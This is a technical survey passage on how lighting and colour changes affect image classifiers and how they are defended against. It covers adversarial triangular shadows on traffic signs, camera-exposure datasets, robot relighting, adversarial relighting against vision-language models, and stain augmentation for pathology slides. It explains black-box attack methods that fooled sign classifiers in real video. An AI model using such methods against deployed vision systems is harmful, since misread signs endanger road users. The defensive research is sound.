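Cast shadows have sharp edges, which the first nine spherical harmonics can't describe even on a flat surface. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) models these shadows directly. The attacker chooses the three corners of a triangle on a traffic sign. The attack then darkens the triangle by multiplying its CIELAB lightness by a factor $k$ and leaves the two color channels unchanged.

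The ratio of shadowed to unshadowed lightness, $k$, is set to 0.43, its average in 400 real photographs. On a white sign, this lowers the stored pixel value from 1.00 to about 0.40, equivalent to losing 87% of the light. That change is about 19 times the usual limit of 8/255 on pixel changes, but it affects only part of the white area.

The color of the shadow may be less realistic. Zhong and colleagues report that $a$ keeps 99% of its value in shadow and $b$ keeps 90%, and conclude that shadows hardly affect color. But they mention lightness values above 100, so they were evidently using the common image format that scales lightness to 255 and adds 128 to $a$ and $b$. In that format, a neutral gray has a $b$ of 128, so keeping 90% lowers it to 115, a shift of 13 units toward blue. Outdoor shadows do tend to be bluish, because light from the sky still reaches them, but the simulated shadows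 don't have this tint.

The search tries different triangles using only the classifier's confidence scores, not its weights. The shadows it found fooled a network trained on LISA, a set of American signs, on 98.2% of test images, and one trained on GTSRB, a set of German signs, on 90.5%. Even with $k=0.7$, a pale shadow that leaves a white surface with about 41% of its light, the attack succeeded on 72.7% of LISA images and 66.7% of GTSRB images.

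These results carried over to real shadows better than the face attack did to a real lamp. Zhong and colleagues cast shadows on five signs and filmed each one while moving toward it. The classifier misread 95% to 100% of the frames. During the search for these shadows, they had averaged the classifier's score over randomly altered copies of the image so that the shadows would still work when distance, angle and brightness changed.

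As a defense, they wanted to train on the worst shadow for each image but judged the search too slow. Instead, they added a shadow with random corners and a random $k$ to each training image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Signs the attack failed to fool | Average tries when it succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LISA, ordinary | 99.6% | 1.7% | 91 |
| LISA, random shadows | 99.6% | 40.9% | 850 |
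| GTSRB, ordinary | 99.0% | 9.5% | 127 |
| GTSRB, random shadows | 98.9% | 25.6% | 465 |

Training on random shadows barely reduced clean accuracy and made the attack much slower, but the attack still fooled the networks on most signs. Searching for harmful shadows during training might work better. Seven numbers define each shadow, six for the triangle's coordinates and one for its darkness, so random draws could easily miss the few harmful combinations for a particular sign.

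Zhong and colleagues tested the retrained networks only on simulated shadows. They used the original networks for the films of real signs, so there is no evidence on whether the defense helps with real shadows. They also did not report how often an ordinary network misreads a sign under a random shadow, which is the figure that matters for shadows from trees and lampposts. The average of 91 tries on LISA suggests that a typical shadow does much less harm than the worst one.

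### What happens in front of a real camera?

Testing a model on real light requires many photographs of the same things under different conditions. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset, ImageNet-ES, with 202,000 photographs, in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with two ceiling lamps on or off, while varying the camera's sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture.

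They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on the original pictures, on ImageNet-C, and on ImageNet-ES. "Simple changes" are color jitter and two operations that alter tones, solarize and posterize. "Strong changes" are AugMix and DeepAugment.

| Training images | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| + simple changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
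| + simple and strong changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half from the camera | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half from the camera, + simple changes | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Half from the camera, + simple and strong changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

In Baek and colleagues' comparison, AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on digital corruptions by about 6 points but did not improve it on real photographs. Training on real photographs raised accuracy on real photographs by 6 points and barely changed it on the corruptions. This agrees with Oala and colleagues' finding that corruption benchmarks can be a poor guide to camera changes. However, the comparison favors training on real photographs, because the training photographs came from the same studio, screen and camera as the test set. Only the pictures and some of the settings differed.

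In a second comparison by Baek and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% across the manual camera settings, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 50.2%. This seems to contradict the first comparison, but the higher-scoring network was also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet. The extra data may explain the gain, since the augmentation alone gave no benefit in the fine-tuning experiment.

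Room light had a small effect in this dataset. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the network. Camera settings had a much larger effect on accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original pictures, 80.1% on photographs taken with the best manual setting, and 32.2% with automatic exposure. Newer models lose much less accuracy, and the largest DINOv2 model still scored 84.3% with automatic exposure.

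The lamps probably mattered so little because a screen makes its own light. They could add a haze to the picture but couldn't shade the objects in it or change their color much. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that displays don't behave like real objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced their follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses printed pictures instead. According to *Measurement Plasticity*, it has 192,000 test photographs and six lighting conditions instead of two.

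Prints take on the color of a lamp, but every part of a flat print faces the same way, so in the shading formula a distant lamp multiplies the whole picture by the same three factors. A global color change can imitate this fairly well, except for glare and uneven lighting from nearby lamps. Neither dataset tests a change like moving the light around the gray ball.

None of the networks in Baek and colleagues' main comparisons had adversarial training, against either pixel or color changes. It is hard to guess how such networks would do, because pixel-norm training handles the noise from high ISO settings well but the flattened contrast from bad exposure badly. The nearest evidence on changes between day and night comes from Shu and colleagues, whose search over a network's internal signals improved results on computer-generated images of streets at night, not on photographs.

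### Robots under changed light

Lighting failures are easy to measure in robots that act on camera images, because the robot either completes the task or doesn't. The methods that have helped these robots so far rely mainly on more varied training images.

*Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) takes recordings made under white light and generates versions that approximate other lighting. The robot then tried to pick up objects under six lighting conditions it had not trained on, in about 1,000 real trials. Training without any color changes led to a major drop in success under everyday lighting, except when the light was merely dim. Physically based relighting improved the results. The experiment also included color jitter, the usual simple remedy, as a baseline.

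Relighting can be accurate when it combines photographs taken under separate lamps, because light adds up. If a gray patch has a linear value of 0.25 under each of two lamps, it has 0.50 under both together. The stored values don't add up this way, since the same patch is stored as 0.53 under each lamp alone and 0.73 under both. *RoboLight* (2026) uses the additivity of light in a dataset of robot recordings from a closed box with controlled lamps, where the robot repeats the same movements and only the light changes. Such recordings could supply the realistic family of lighting changes, including shading and cast shadows, that adversarial training needs.

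Networks can also become more tolerant of lighting changes without training on them. *RoboAug* (2026) reports tests on ten tasks under 20 new lighting conditions, some of which changed while the robot was working. On one task, its method succeeded 75% of the time, versus 30% for the best rival. Its training replaced backgrounds and taught the network to tell the important regions apart, but included no artificial lighting changes.

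The reason for such gains is often unclear. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), a robot model that predicts future images before it acts did better than the models it was compared with under blue, red, pink, green and warm white light. The paper partly attributes this to random image changes used to train the image predictor. Another model that predicts images was not similarly robust, so prediction isn't enough by itself.

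Cameras can compensate for a change in room light before the image reaches the model. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four robot models in 80 real trials, half of them with the room light cut to about one eleventh. With fixed exposure, a stored pixel value of 0.50 would have fallen to about 0.16, but the cameras compensated and the images were barely darker. The experiment therefore revealed more about the cameras than about the models, since a robot could pass such a test without ever receiving a dark image.

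### Searching for bad light against vision-language models

Adversarial lighting has also reached vision-language models. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, describe the light as several soft spots on the picture. Each has a position $(x_i,y_i)$, a strength $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$, and the total at point $z$ is

$$F(z)=\sum_i I_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right).$$

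An image-generating network called IC-Light then redraws the photograph under that light. The search can't use gradients through IC-Light, so it samples many arrangements of spots, keeps those that most reduce CLIP's confidence in the correct label, and samples again near them. It also penalizes large visible changes and spots that are too close together. The resulting images also lowered the performance of LLaVA-1.6.

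This family can brighten one side of an object and darken the other, as a real lamp does. But the spots lie on the flat picture, so a nearby face and a distant wall receive the same light if they appear next to each other. IC-Light then redraws the image to make the lighting look physically reasonable, which can also slightly alter the object, so a failure might come from that alteration instead of the lighting. Photographing some of the same scenes under matching lamps would separate these two causes, as the test with the volunteer's face began to do.

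## What is lost when a classifier learns to ignore color?

A classifier can ignore hue and lose little accuracy on most standard benchmarks. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello et al., 2023), training with random color jitter changed accuracy on unaltered images by −2.1 to +4.1 points across eight datasets. These figures average over all classes, so accuracy could still have fallen sharply on classes that differ mainly in color. For example, a classifier can distinguish a red signal light from a green one of the same shape and position only by color.

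The colors in a photograph depend on both the light and the object. A classifier can almost always ignore the color of the light safely, because a yellow lamp doesn't change how ripe a tomato is. But if it also ignores the color of the tomato, it loses evidence of ripeness. Color also distinguishes some birds and flowers of similar shape, and in stained tissue it can be evidence of disease. Training on recolored images doesn't separate the light's color from the object's, so it can teach a network to ignore both.

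### Two flowers that differ in hue

Suppose two species of flower are equally common and hue is the only clue. The hues of species A follow a bell curve centered at +40 degrees (orange) with a standard deviation of 20. Those of species B center on −40 degrees (pink) with the same spread. The best rule is to answer A above the midpoint, 0, and B below it. An A flower is on the correct side if its hue is less than two standard deviations below its average, so the accuracy is

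$$\Phi(40/20)=\Phi(2)\approx 97.7\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. By symmetry, B has the same accuracy.

An attacker who can shift hue by 30 degrees moves every A flower down and every B flower up. Each average is then 10 degrees from the midpoint, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(10/20)\approx69.1\%$.

If the shift $s$ is instead random, with every value from −30 to +30 equally likely, the accuracy is an average over $s$. Substituting $u=(40+s)/20$ gives

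$$\frac1{60}\int_{-30}^{30}\Phi\Big(\frac{40+s}{20}\Big)ds=\frac13\int_{0.5}^{3.5}\Phi(u)\,du=\frac13\Big[u\,\Phi(u)+\phi(u)\Big]_{0.5}^{3.5}\approx\frac{3.500-0.698}{3}\approx93.4\%,$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve.

Adversarial training can't raise the 69.1% accuracy. After the attack, the hues form two bell curves centered at +10 and −10, and no rule based on hue can separate them better than a cutoff at the midpoint. If the attack can shift hues by up to 40 degrees, it can make the curves coincide, and the classifier can do no better than chance.

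A robust classifier therefore needs another clue. Suppose shape alone gives 80% accuracy and, within each species, also follows a bell curve and is independent of hue. The best rule adds the two clues, weighting each by the distance from its class averages to the midpoint in standard deviations, which is 2 for hue and 0.84 for shape. A 30-degree attack reduces hue's distance, and so its weight in a robust rule, to 0.5.

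| Rule | Unaltered images | Attack up to 30° | Attack up to 40° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for unaltered images | 98.5% | 78.4% | 62.8% |
| Best for 30° attacks | 96.0% | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Shape only | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Preparing a classifier for 30-degree hue shifts lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 5.2. Preparing it for shifts of 40 degrees or more means ignoring hue altogether, which lowers clean accuracy by 18.5 points. The loss of clean accuracy can therefore grow steeply once the largest allowed shift approaches the real hue difference between the classes.

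### When does a shift change the correct label?

A 30-degree shift can move an A flower from a hue of +20 to −10. Among unaltered flowers, the odds of A against B at hue $h$ are $e^{h/5}$, so at −10 degrees B is about 7.4 times as likely as A. If a colored lamp caused the shift, the plant is still an A and the training label is right.

Now suppose the classifier must label fruit as unripe if its hue is above 0 and ripe if it is below 0. If the fruit itself changes from +20 to −10, it has ripened and its correct label has changed. Training the classifier to keep the old label would teach it to call ripe fruit unripe.

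A single image may not show which of these happened, but the rest of the scene often helps. A colored lamp also tints white petals and gray stones, so a classifier could in principle estimate the color of the light and correct for it. A hue rotation leaves grays unchanged, which removes that clue.

### How much do ordinary networks use color?

De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, removed color information from 49,101 ImageNet validation photographs and tested existing networks on the altered images. Setting every hue to 0 makes all the colors red, and setting saturation to 0 makes the image gray. The last column shows accuracy when only the blue channel remains.

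| Network | Original | All hues red | No saturation | Blue only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 35.6% | 32.6% | 0.9% |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% | 9.6% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 67.6% | 67.4% | 18.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8% | 79.9% | 79.7% | 61.6% |

When saturation is removed, the ResNet loses 11 points, but EfficientNet-B7, a larger and newer network, loses only 5. Part of this loss occurs because the networks were trained on color photographs and gray ones were unfamiliar, not because they needed color. Setting HSV saturation to 0 also turns pure blue and pure yellow into the same white, which erases the edge between them.

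The errors suggest that networks use certain colors as evidence for certain classes. When all hues were set to red, predictions shifted toward meat markets, pomegranates and red wine. For blue images, networks tended to predict jellyfish or night scenes. Even an overall color cast can be a useful clue in photographs of the sea, so a classifier that ignores it may lose some accuracy.

De and Pedersen do not report accuracy for each class, but they cite a study by Buhrmester and colleagues, which concluded that color matters a great deal for recognizing landscapes, deserts, and wild animals such as deer, foxes, rabbits and beavers.

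Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, blended 50,000 ImageNet photographs with each of 27 flat colors. Blending also reduces contrast, but black, gray and white overlays do this without adding a tint, so they isolate the effect of contrast. A DenseNet with 82.1% accuracy on the originals lost between 1.3 and 2.6 points with these neutral overlays and between 14 and 19 points with the six strongest colors (red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow), so most of the damage from those colors comes from the tint.

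Despite Hu and Shi's conclusion about depth, mentioned earlier, their own figures suggest that deeper networks are somewhat more robust. Averaged over the six strong colors, ResNet18 loses 37 points and ResNet152 loses 28. (The paper's two tables give different results for ResNet50, so even this comparison is uncertain.)

### Does adversarial training increase the use of color?

Adversarially trained networks are only slightly better than ordinary ones at classifying images reduced to their average color. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, an ordinary ResNet18 classified 8.0% of such CIFAR-10 images correctly and an adversarially trained one 17.6%, while guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, adversarial training raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 0.26% to 0.43%, while guessing would give 0.1%.

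The paper suggests that robust networks have less effective capacity and therefore fall back on simple features such as color. Another possible explanation is that small pixel changes leave color mostly intact, so pixel-norm training gives a network little reason to discard it. Changing each stored value by at most 8/255 can move the hue of the orange pixel from earlier examples by only about 6 degrees, and in the flower example the midpoint rule is still $\Phi(1.7)\approx95.5\%$ accurate under a 6-degree attack. Training on large hue shifts, by contrast, gives a network a reason to discard color.

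However, De and Pedersen also tested EfficientNets trained with AdvProp, which mixes adversarial examples into training but normalizes the network's internal signals separately for them. Across eight network sizes, AdvProp raised accuracy on images without saturation by 1.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 points on the originals, so these networks seem to depend slightly less on color. The two findings are compatible because a network can get better at using both color without shape, as in one test, and shape without color, as in the other.

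### The cost of training without color

Measuring how much a network needs color, and not just how much it uses color when available, requires removing color from the training images as well as the test images. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) compared ResNets trained on color and grayscale versions of six datasets. Training on grayscale raised the error rate by 1.1 percentage points on Caltech-101 (a collection of everyday objects), 0.6 on CIFAR-10, and about 0.1 or less on CIFAR-100 and STL-10. It lowered the error rate by 0.7 points on car models and 1.1 on pet breeds. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

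The drop in accuracy isn't always this small. Laidlaw and Feizi's network lost 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 with grayscale conversion. Still, the average drop is modest because color rarely defines the classes in these datasets. Car makers sell the same model in many colors, so ignoring paint color may even help.

At the opposite extreme, Lengyel and colleagues colored handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained networks to classify both the digit and its color, which made 30 classes. Some classes had far fewer training examples than others.

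| Network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 71.6% |
| Ordinary, grayscale images | 24.2% |
| Color-equivariant | 91.4% |
| Color-equivariant, color pooled at the end | 29.4% |

A network that recognizes every digit but can't identify its color would be right a third of the time, so the second and fourth networks could hardly do much better. Random color jitter caused the same failure, lowering even the color-equivariant network's accuracy to about that of the network with pooling.

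In a second version, the task was to name only the digit. Each digit had its own typical hue, 36 degrees from the next, and Lengyel and colleagues varied the spread around it. Once the standard deviation reached about 48 degrees, color was mostly noise, and the color-equivariant network did better with pooling than without. As in the flower example, whether ignoring color helps or hurts depends on how far apart the classes are in color compared with the variation within each class.

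### Canceling the light by comparing neighbors

One way to ignore the light without ignoring the object is to give the network differences between neighboring pixels. In *Laplacian of Logarithm as Illuminant-Invariant Input Space*, Funt and Zhu (2022) take the logarithm of each stored color value. For each pixel, they then add the logarithms of the four adjacent pixels and subtract four times its own logarithm.

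To see why this cancels the light, let $e$ be the strength of the light in one channel and $s_i$ the surface's response at pixel $i$. If the tone curve is a pure power of $1/\gamma$, the stored value is $I_i=(e\,s_i)^{1/\gamma}$. With pixel 0 in the center and its neighbors numbered 1 to 4,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log I_i-4\log I_0=\frac1\gamma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log s_i-4\log s_0\Big)+\frac1\gamma\big(4\log e-4\log e\big).$$

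The last bracket is zero, so $e$ disappears. The light can vary across the picture, as long as it is nearly the same for adjacent pixels.

If the orange pixel, with stored values of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, sits on a gray background of 0.50, the blue-channel result is $4\log(0.50/0.20)\approx3.67$. Bluer light that multiplies both blue values by 1.37 raises them to 0.685 and 0.274, but their ratio stays at 2.5, so the result doesn't change. The red and green results are −1.88 and 0.89. The three results show that the pixel is redder and less blue than its surroundings, so they preserve the object's relative color.

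Absolute color is lost when each pixel is described only relative to its surroundings. A gray pixel surrounded by orange gives the same three numbers as a bright blue pixel of (0.25, 0.50, 1.00) surrounded by a gray of 0.40. In principle, the whole picture can be recovered from these differences, apart from one unknown factor per channel, if the differences at its borders are also known. But a network has to combine many small differences to compare distant objects.

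Funt and Zhu trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with and without simulated lighting changes. Each change multiplied the image's color channels by random gains between 0.6 and 1.4, which were either constant or varied gradually across the image.

| Network input | Light in training | Accuracy, original light | Accuracy, changed light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored RGB values | Original | 76.0% | 68.7% |
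| Stored RGB values | Changed | 68.9% | 71.0% |
| Laplacian of the logarithm | Original | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| Laplacian of the logarithm | Changed | 74.9% | 75.0% |

With the new input, the network scores half a point lower in the original light but avoids almost all of the loss when the light changes. The test favors this method, because the simulated gains are exactly what the algebra cancels. The second row is surprising. Gains near 1 were part of the training range, so that network should have done about as well in the original light as in changed light, yet it scored 2 points lower in the original light. It may not have been trained well, which would make the comparison with random augmentation too favorable to the new input.

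A test on real photographs is more convincing. Funt and Zhu used 2,700 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows one scene, lit only by a flash in one photograph and only by the existing light in the other. Networks trained on the flash photographs and tested on the others scored 67.7% with RGB values and 73.7% with the Laplacian. With the two sets swapped, the scores were 68.5% and 74.5%. When the light matched in training and testing, using the Laplacian lowered the score by only about 0.1 points. Some of the loss from changing the light remained, probably because the scenes include moving shadows and highlights, which the algebra doesn't cover.

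The method would not cancel the light exactly under the S-shaped tone curve in the section on white balance, because that curve changed dark and bright pixels by different factors. Clipped values don't cancel either. Logarithms also amplify noise in dark pixels. An error of one stored level, from 2 to 3, changes the logarithm by 0.41, while an error from 200 to 201 changes it by only 0.005.

### An edge map that ignores brightness

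Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, discard more. Their first layer, CIConv, turns a color photograph into a single-channel map of edges. The most successful version, called W, measures how quickly brightness and two color signals change from pixel to pixel, then divides by the local brightness. For brightness $E$, the horizontal part is

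$$W_x=\frac{E_x}{E},$$

where $E_x$ is the rate of change of $E$ across the picture. Halving the light halves both $E_x$ and $E$, so $W_x$ stays the same. The layer squares all these ratios, adds them and takes a logarithm. Training also chooses how much to blur the picture first, since a finer map keeps more detail but also more noise.

Lengyel and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on daytime photographs of ten kinds of object and tested them on night photographs. Night accuracy was 48.3% with ordinary training and 59.7% with W, even though both networks were also trained with random changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. Daytime accuracy was about the same, at 80.4% with ordinary training and 81.5% with W.

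W cancels changes in the strength of the light but not in its color. Another version, N, is designed to cancel both and to ignore shading, but it did worse than W. Removing more unwanted variation can also remove useful edges.

W also discards most of the object's color, because it records how strong an edge is but not which side is red. Lengyel and colleagues later found that W lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 65.8% on ImageNet and from 93.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10. Missing color can't explain much of the CIFAR-10 drop, since networks trained on grayscale versions of those images do far better. Edge maps of such small images probably leave out too much other detail.

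### Sharing shapes across colors

A color-equivariant network is designed to recognize a shape in any color without losing the information about which color it was. Equivariant layers keep that information because their output changes in a predictable way when the hue changes, whereas an invariant layer's output stays the same.

Lengyel and colleagues achieve this by applying each filter in several hue-rotated versions. For example, rotating a red-minus-blue filter by 120 and 240 degrees gives green minus red and blue minus green. For the orange pixel, the three outputs are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. Rotating the pixel's hue by 120 degrees changes its values to 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40, and the outputs become −0.2, 0.6 and −0.4, the same three numbers in a different order. Later layers can use the order to identify the color, or ignore the color by pooling, which keeps only the largest number, 0.6.

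The next table shows results for ResNet-18 networks. The hue-shifted figures are averages over shifts around the whole color wheel. "Two stages" means that only the first two of the network's four stages are color-equivariant.

| Network | Flowers | Flowers, hue-shifted | Cars | Cars, hue-shifted | ImageNet | ImageNet, hue-shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
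| Ordinary + color jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Edge map W | 68.7% | 59.0% | 79.5% | 78.7% | 65.8% | 64.6% |
| Equivariant, two stages | 68.4% | 33.3% | 77.1% | 68.2% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Equivariant, two stages + color jitter | 71.7% | 71.4% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.4% | 68.7% |
| Equivariant throughout + color jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |

The ordinary flower classifier relies so heavily on hue that its accuracy falls to 13.4% when the hue is shifted. But the network trained with color jitter is slightly more accurate on unaltered flowers, and hue shifts hardly affect it. An ordinary network's heavy use of color is therefore poor evidence that the task requires color.

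For hue shifts alone, color jitter helps more than the equivariant design, and combining the two works best on flowers. One possible reason is that shifting the whole picture's hue preserves the color differences within it. A flower with a yellow center and purple petals still has two contrasting colors after the shift, and an equivariant network may be better at using that contrast.

The design has two main drawbacks. With three hue rotations throughout, a ResNet-18 needs 2.9 times as many arithmetic operations, even after Lengyel and colleagues narrowed its layers to keep the number of parameters about the same. The robustness to hue shifts also depends on pooling at the end, without which the network behaved like an ordinary one. The design therefore lets a network keep or discard color, but someone still has to decide which the task needs.

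Rotating filters by angles other than multiples of 120 degrees can also produce impossible colors, with values below 0 or above 1. Yang and colleagues avoid this by rotating the hue of the input image instead, which cut the equivariance error by a factor of more than a thousand. With four rotations, their network lowered the error rate on car models from 25.4% to 20.4% and on pet breeds from 31.5% to 27.4%, but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 32.0% to 34.7%. A version that handled only changes in saturation did worse than an ordinary network on all six datasets, including by 9 points on Caltech-101.

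These hue-equivariant designs are better suited to objects that come in many colors, while Funt and Zhu's input is better suited to changes in the light.

### Models that answer questions about color

Whether color matters for a vision-language model depends on the question. The model should identify a banana as a banana whether it is green or yellow, but its answer about whether the banana is ripe should depend on the color. Training its image encoder to ignore color would help it identify the fruit but ruin its answers about ripeness.

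In *ColorBench*, Liang and colleagues tested whether 32 models could identify colors and reason about them, in addition to the hue-shift test described earlier. The differences between models were small, which the researchers take as a sign that developers have neglected color understanding. A model that ignored color entirely could pass the hue-shift test, so a high score on it is not enough to show that a model handles color well.

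## What do differently stained tissue slides show about color training?

Randomly changing the stain in training images makes tissue classifiers much more accurate at hospitals that supplied none of the training slides. One experiment found that searching for the stain change the classifier handles worst works even better, but it tested only one new hospital and did not set the same limits on random and searched changes.

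Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of tissue under a microscope. The slices are nearly transparent, so laboratories dye them first, usually with hematoxylin, which colors cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which colors the rest of the cell and the connective tissue pink. Dye recipes vary between laboratories, and digital scanners record color differently, so the same kind of tissue can look pale pink from one hospital and deep purple from another.

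Stained tissue slides are a useful test of color training because physics describes much of their color change and because researchers can train on slides from some hospitals and test on slides from others. The color differences in the test images are then real rather than simulated.

### From color to amounts of dye

Each thin layer of dye absorbs a fixed share of the light that reaches it, so the light falls exponentially with the amount of dye. This is the Beer-Lambert law. For color channel $c$ and two dyes,

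$$I_c=I_0\,e^{-(W_{c,H}\,h_H+W_{c,E}\,h_E)}.$$

Here $I_0$ is the light that passes through bare glass, $h_H$ and $h_E$ are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin, and each $W$ is how strongly one dye absorbs light in that channel. The optical density, $-\ln(I_c/I_0)$, is the sum of the two dyes' contributions, so they can be separated.

Take absorption strengths in red, green and blue of (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) for hematoxylin and (1/9, 8/9, 4/9) for eosin, which are round numbers chosen for this example. A purple pixel in a nucleus lets through 0.52 of the red light, 0.37 of the green and 0.61 of the blue, so its optical densities are about 0.65, 1.00 and 0.50. The red and green channels give

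$$\tfrac23h_H+\tfrac19h_E=0.65,\qquad \tfrac23h_H+\tfrac89h_E=1.00.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $h_E=0.45$, and then $h_H=0.90$. These values also fit the blue channel, since $0.90/3+0.45\times4/9=0.50$. For real pixels, two values rarely fit all three channels exactly, so software computes the closest fit.

Another laboratory might use a stronger dye, so the tissue takes up 20% more of it. The table shows how this changes three pixels.

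| Change | Bare glass | Pink pixel (0.90 eosin only) | Purple pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.37, 0.61 |
| 20% more hematoxylin | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.67 | 0.46, 0.33, 0.57 |
| 20% more eosin | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.38, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.34, 0.58 |

Extra hematoxylin darkens the nucleus but doesn't change the pink pixel. The glass stays white in every row, whereas a white-balance error would tint it. Pixels that start with the same color still match after the change, so a functional threat model can represent these changes. A hue rotation can't, because it never changes the largest of a pixel's three color values.

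The numbers in the table are shares of light, not stored pixel values. A tone curve that is a pure power of 1/2.2 divides every optical density by 2.2. The calculated amounts of dye shrink by the same factor, but a 20% increase in hematoxylin still appears as a 20% increase. Real scanners only approximate such a curve.

### Random stain changes or a standard color?

Stain augmentation randomly varies the colors of the training images. Stain normalization recolors every image, in training and in use, to match a standard. In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019), Tellez, Litjens and colleagues compared the two on four tasks, including finding tumor cells in lymph nodes and telling apart nine types of tissue in bowel cancer. They trained 760 networks on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on nine sets of differently stained slides, all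 but one from other laboratories.

The stain augmentation separates each image into dyes, randomly changes each dye by up to 5% (light) or 20% (strong), and recombines them. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a network scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each figure is an average over the nine test sets, calculated from the paper's results.

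| Normalization | Flips and rotations only | + shape, brightness and contrast changes | + light stain changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.949 |
| Grayscale | 0.863 | 0.939 | – |
| Dye separation | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.915 |
| Neural network | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.946 |

Random stain changes of only 5% raised the average AUC from 0.716 to 0.949. The biggest gain was on lymph-node slides from Utrecht, where AUC rose from 0.177 to 0.968. An AUC far below 0.5 means the network usually scored tumor tissue lower than healthy tissue, so it had probably learned a color cue that was reversed at that hospital. On slides from the training hospital, color augmentation lowered performance by less than 1% on average.

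Strong random shifts of hue and saturation, which don't follow the physics of dyes, gave an average of 0.947, almost the same as the stain changes. HSV jitter also recovered much of the loss from white-balance errors in Afifi and Brown's test, although it couldn't reproduce those errors.

Normalization helped a great deal when training did not vary the color, but it added nothing when training already used stain augmentation. It is also slow. The four methods Tellez and colleagues timed took between 22 minutes and 3.6 hours for one large slide.

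Shen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *RandStainNA*, combined the two remedies by normalizing each training image to a different random standard. In CIELAB, for example, the new lightness of a pixel is

$$l'=\frac{d_v}{d_i}(l-a_i)+a_v,$$

where $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of lightness in the image, and $a_v$ and $d_v$ are the random targets. The other two channels have the same formula. If an image has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the targets are 60 and 15, a pixel at 80 moves to 75. The method draws its targets from bell curves fitted to the training images, so most of the resulting colors resemble ones that a laboratory has actually produced.

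Shen and colleagues trained six kinds of network to recognize eight tissue types and tested them on a separate set of 7,180 image patches. The networks' average accuracy was 76.7% with no color method, 91.8% with the best augmentation, 91.8% with the best normalization and 94.0% with random standards. Normalization did much better here than in the comparison by Tellez and colleagues. It was also clearly more useful than augmentation in a second task, outlining cell nuclei. Overlap with the true outlines (1 is perfect) rose from 0.727 to 0.735 with augmentation, 0.779 with normalization and 0.780 with random standards.

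Camelyon17-WILDS, a standard benchmark, tests whether a network trained on lymph-node slides from three hospitals can detect tumor in small patches of slides from another hospital. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) reached 90.5% accuracy at the test hospital by training with random stain changes. The best of the other methods they tried reached 75.3%. Those methods included general-purpose augmentations and several ways of making the network represent slides from different hospitals similarly.

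### Does searching for the worst stain do better?

Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, replaced the random draw with a search on the same benchmark. For each batch of images, five steps of projected gradient descent look for the stain change that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta_W\|\le\tau_W,\;\|\delta_h\|\le\tau_H} L\Big(f_\theta\big(I_0\,e^{-(W+\delta_W)(h\odot(1+\delta_h))}\big),\,y\Big).$$

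This is the Beer-Lambert law with two adjustments. $\delta_h$ multiplies the amount of each dye, and $\delta_W$ changes each dye's color by rotating its absorption strengths. The network $f_\theta$ then trains on the result with the correct label $y$.

| Training | Accuracy at the unseen hospital | Spread over five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searched stain changes | 93.9% | 1.6 |
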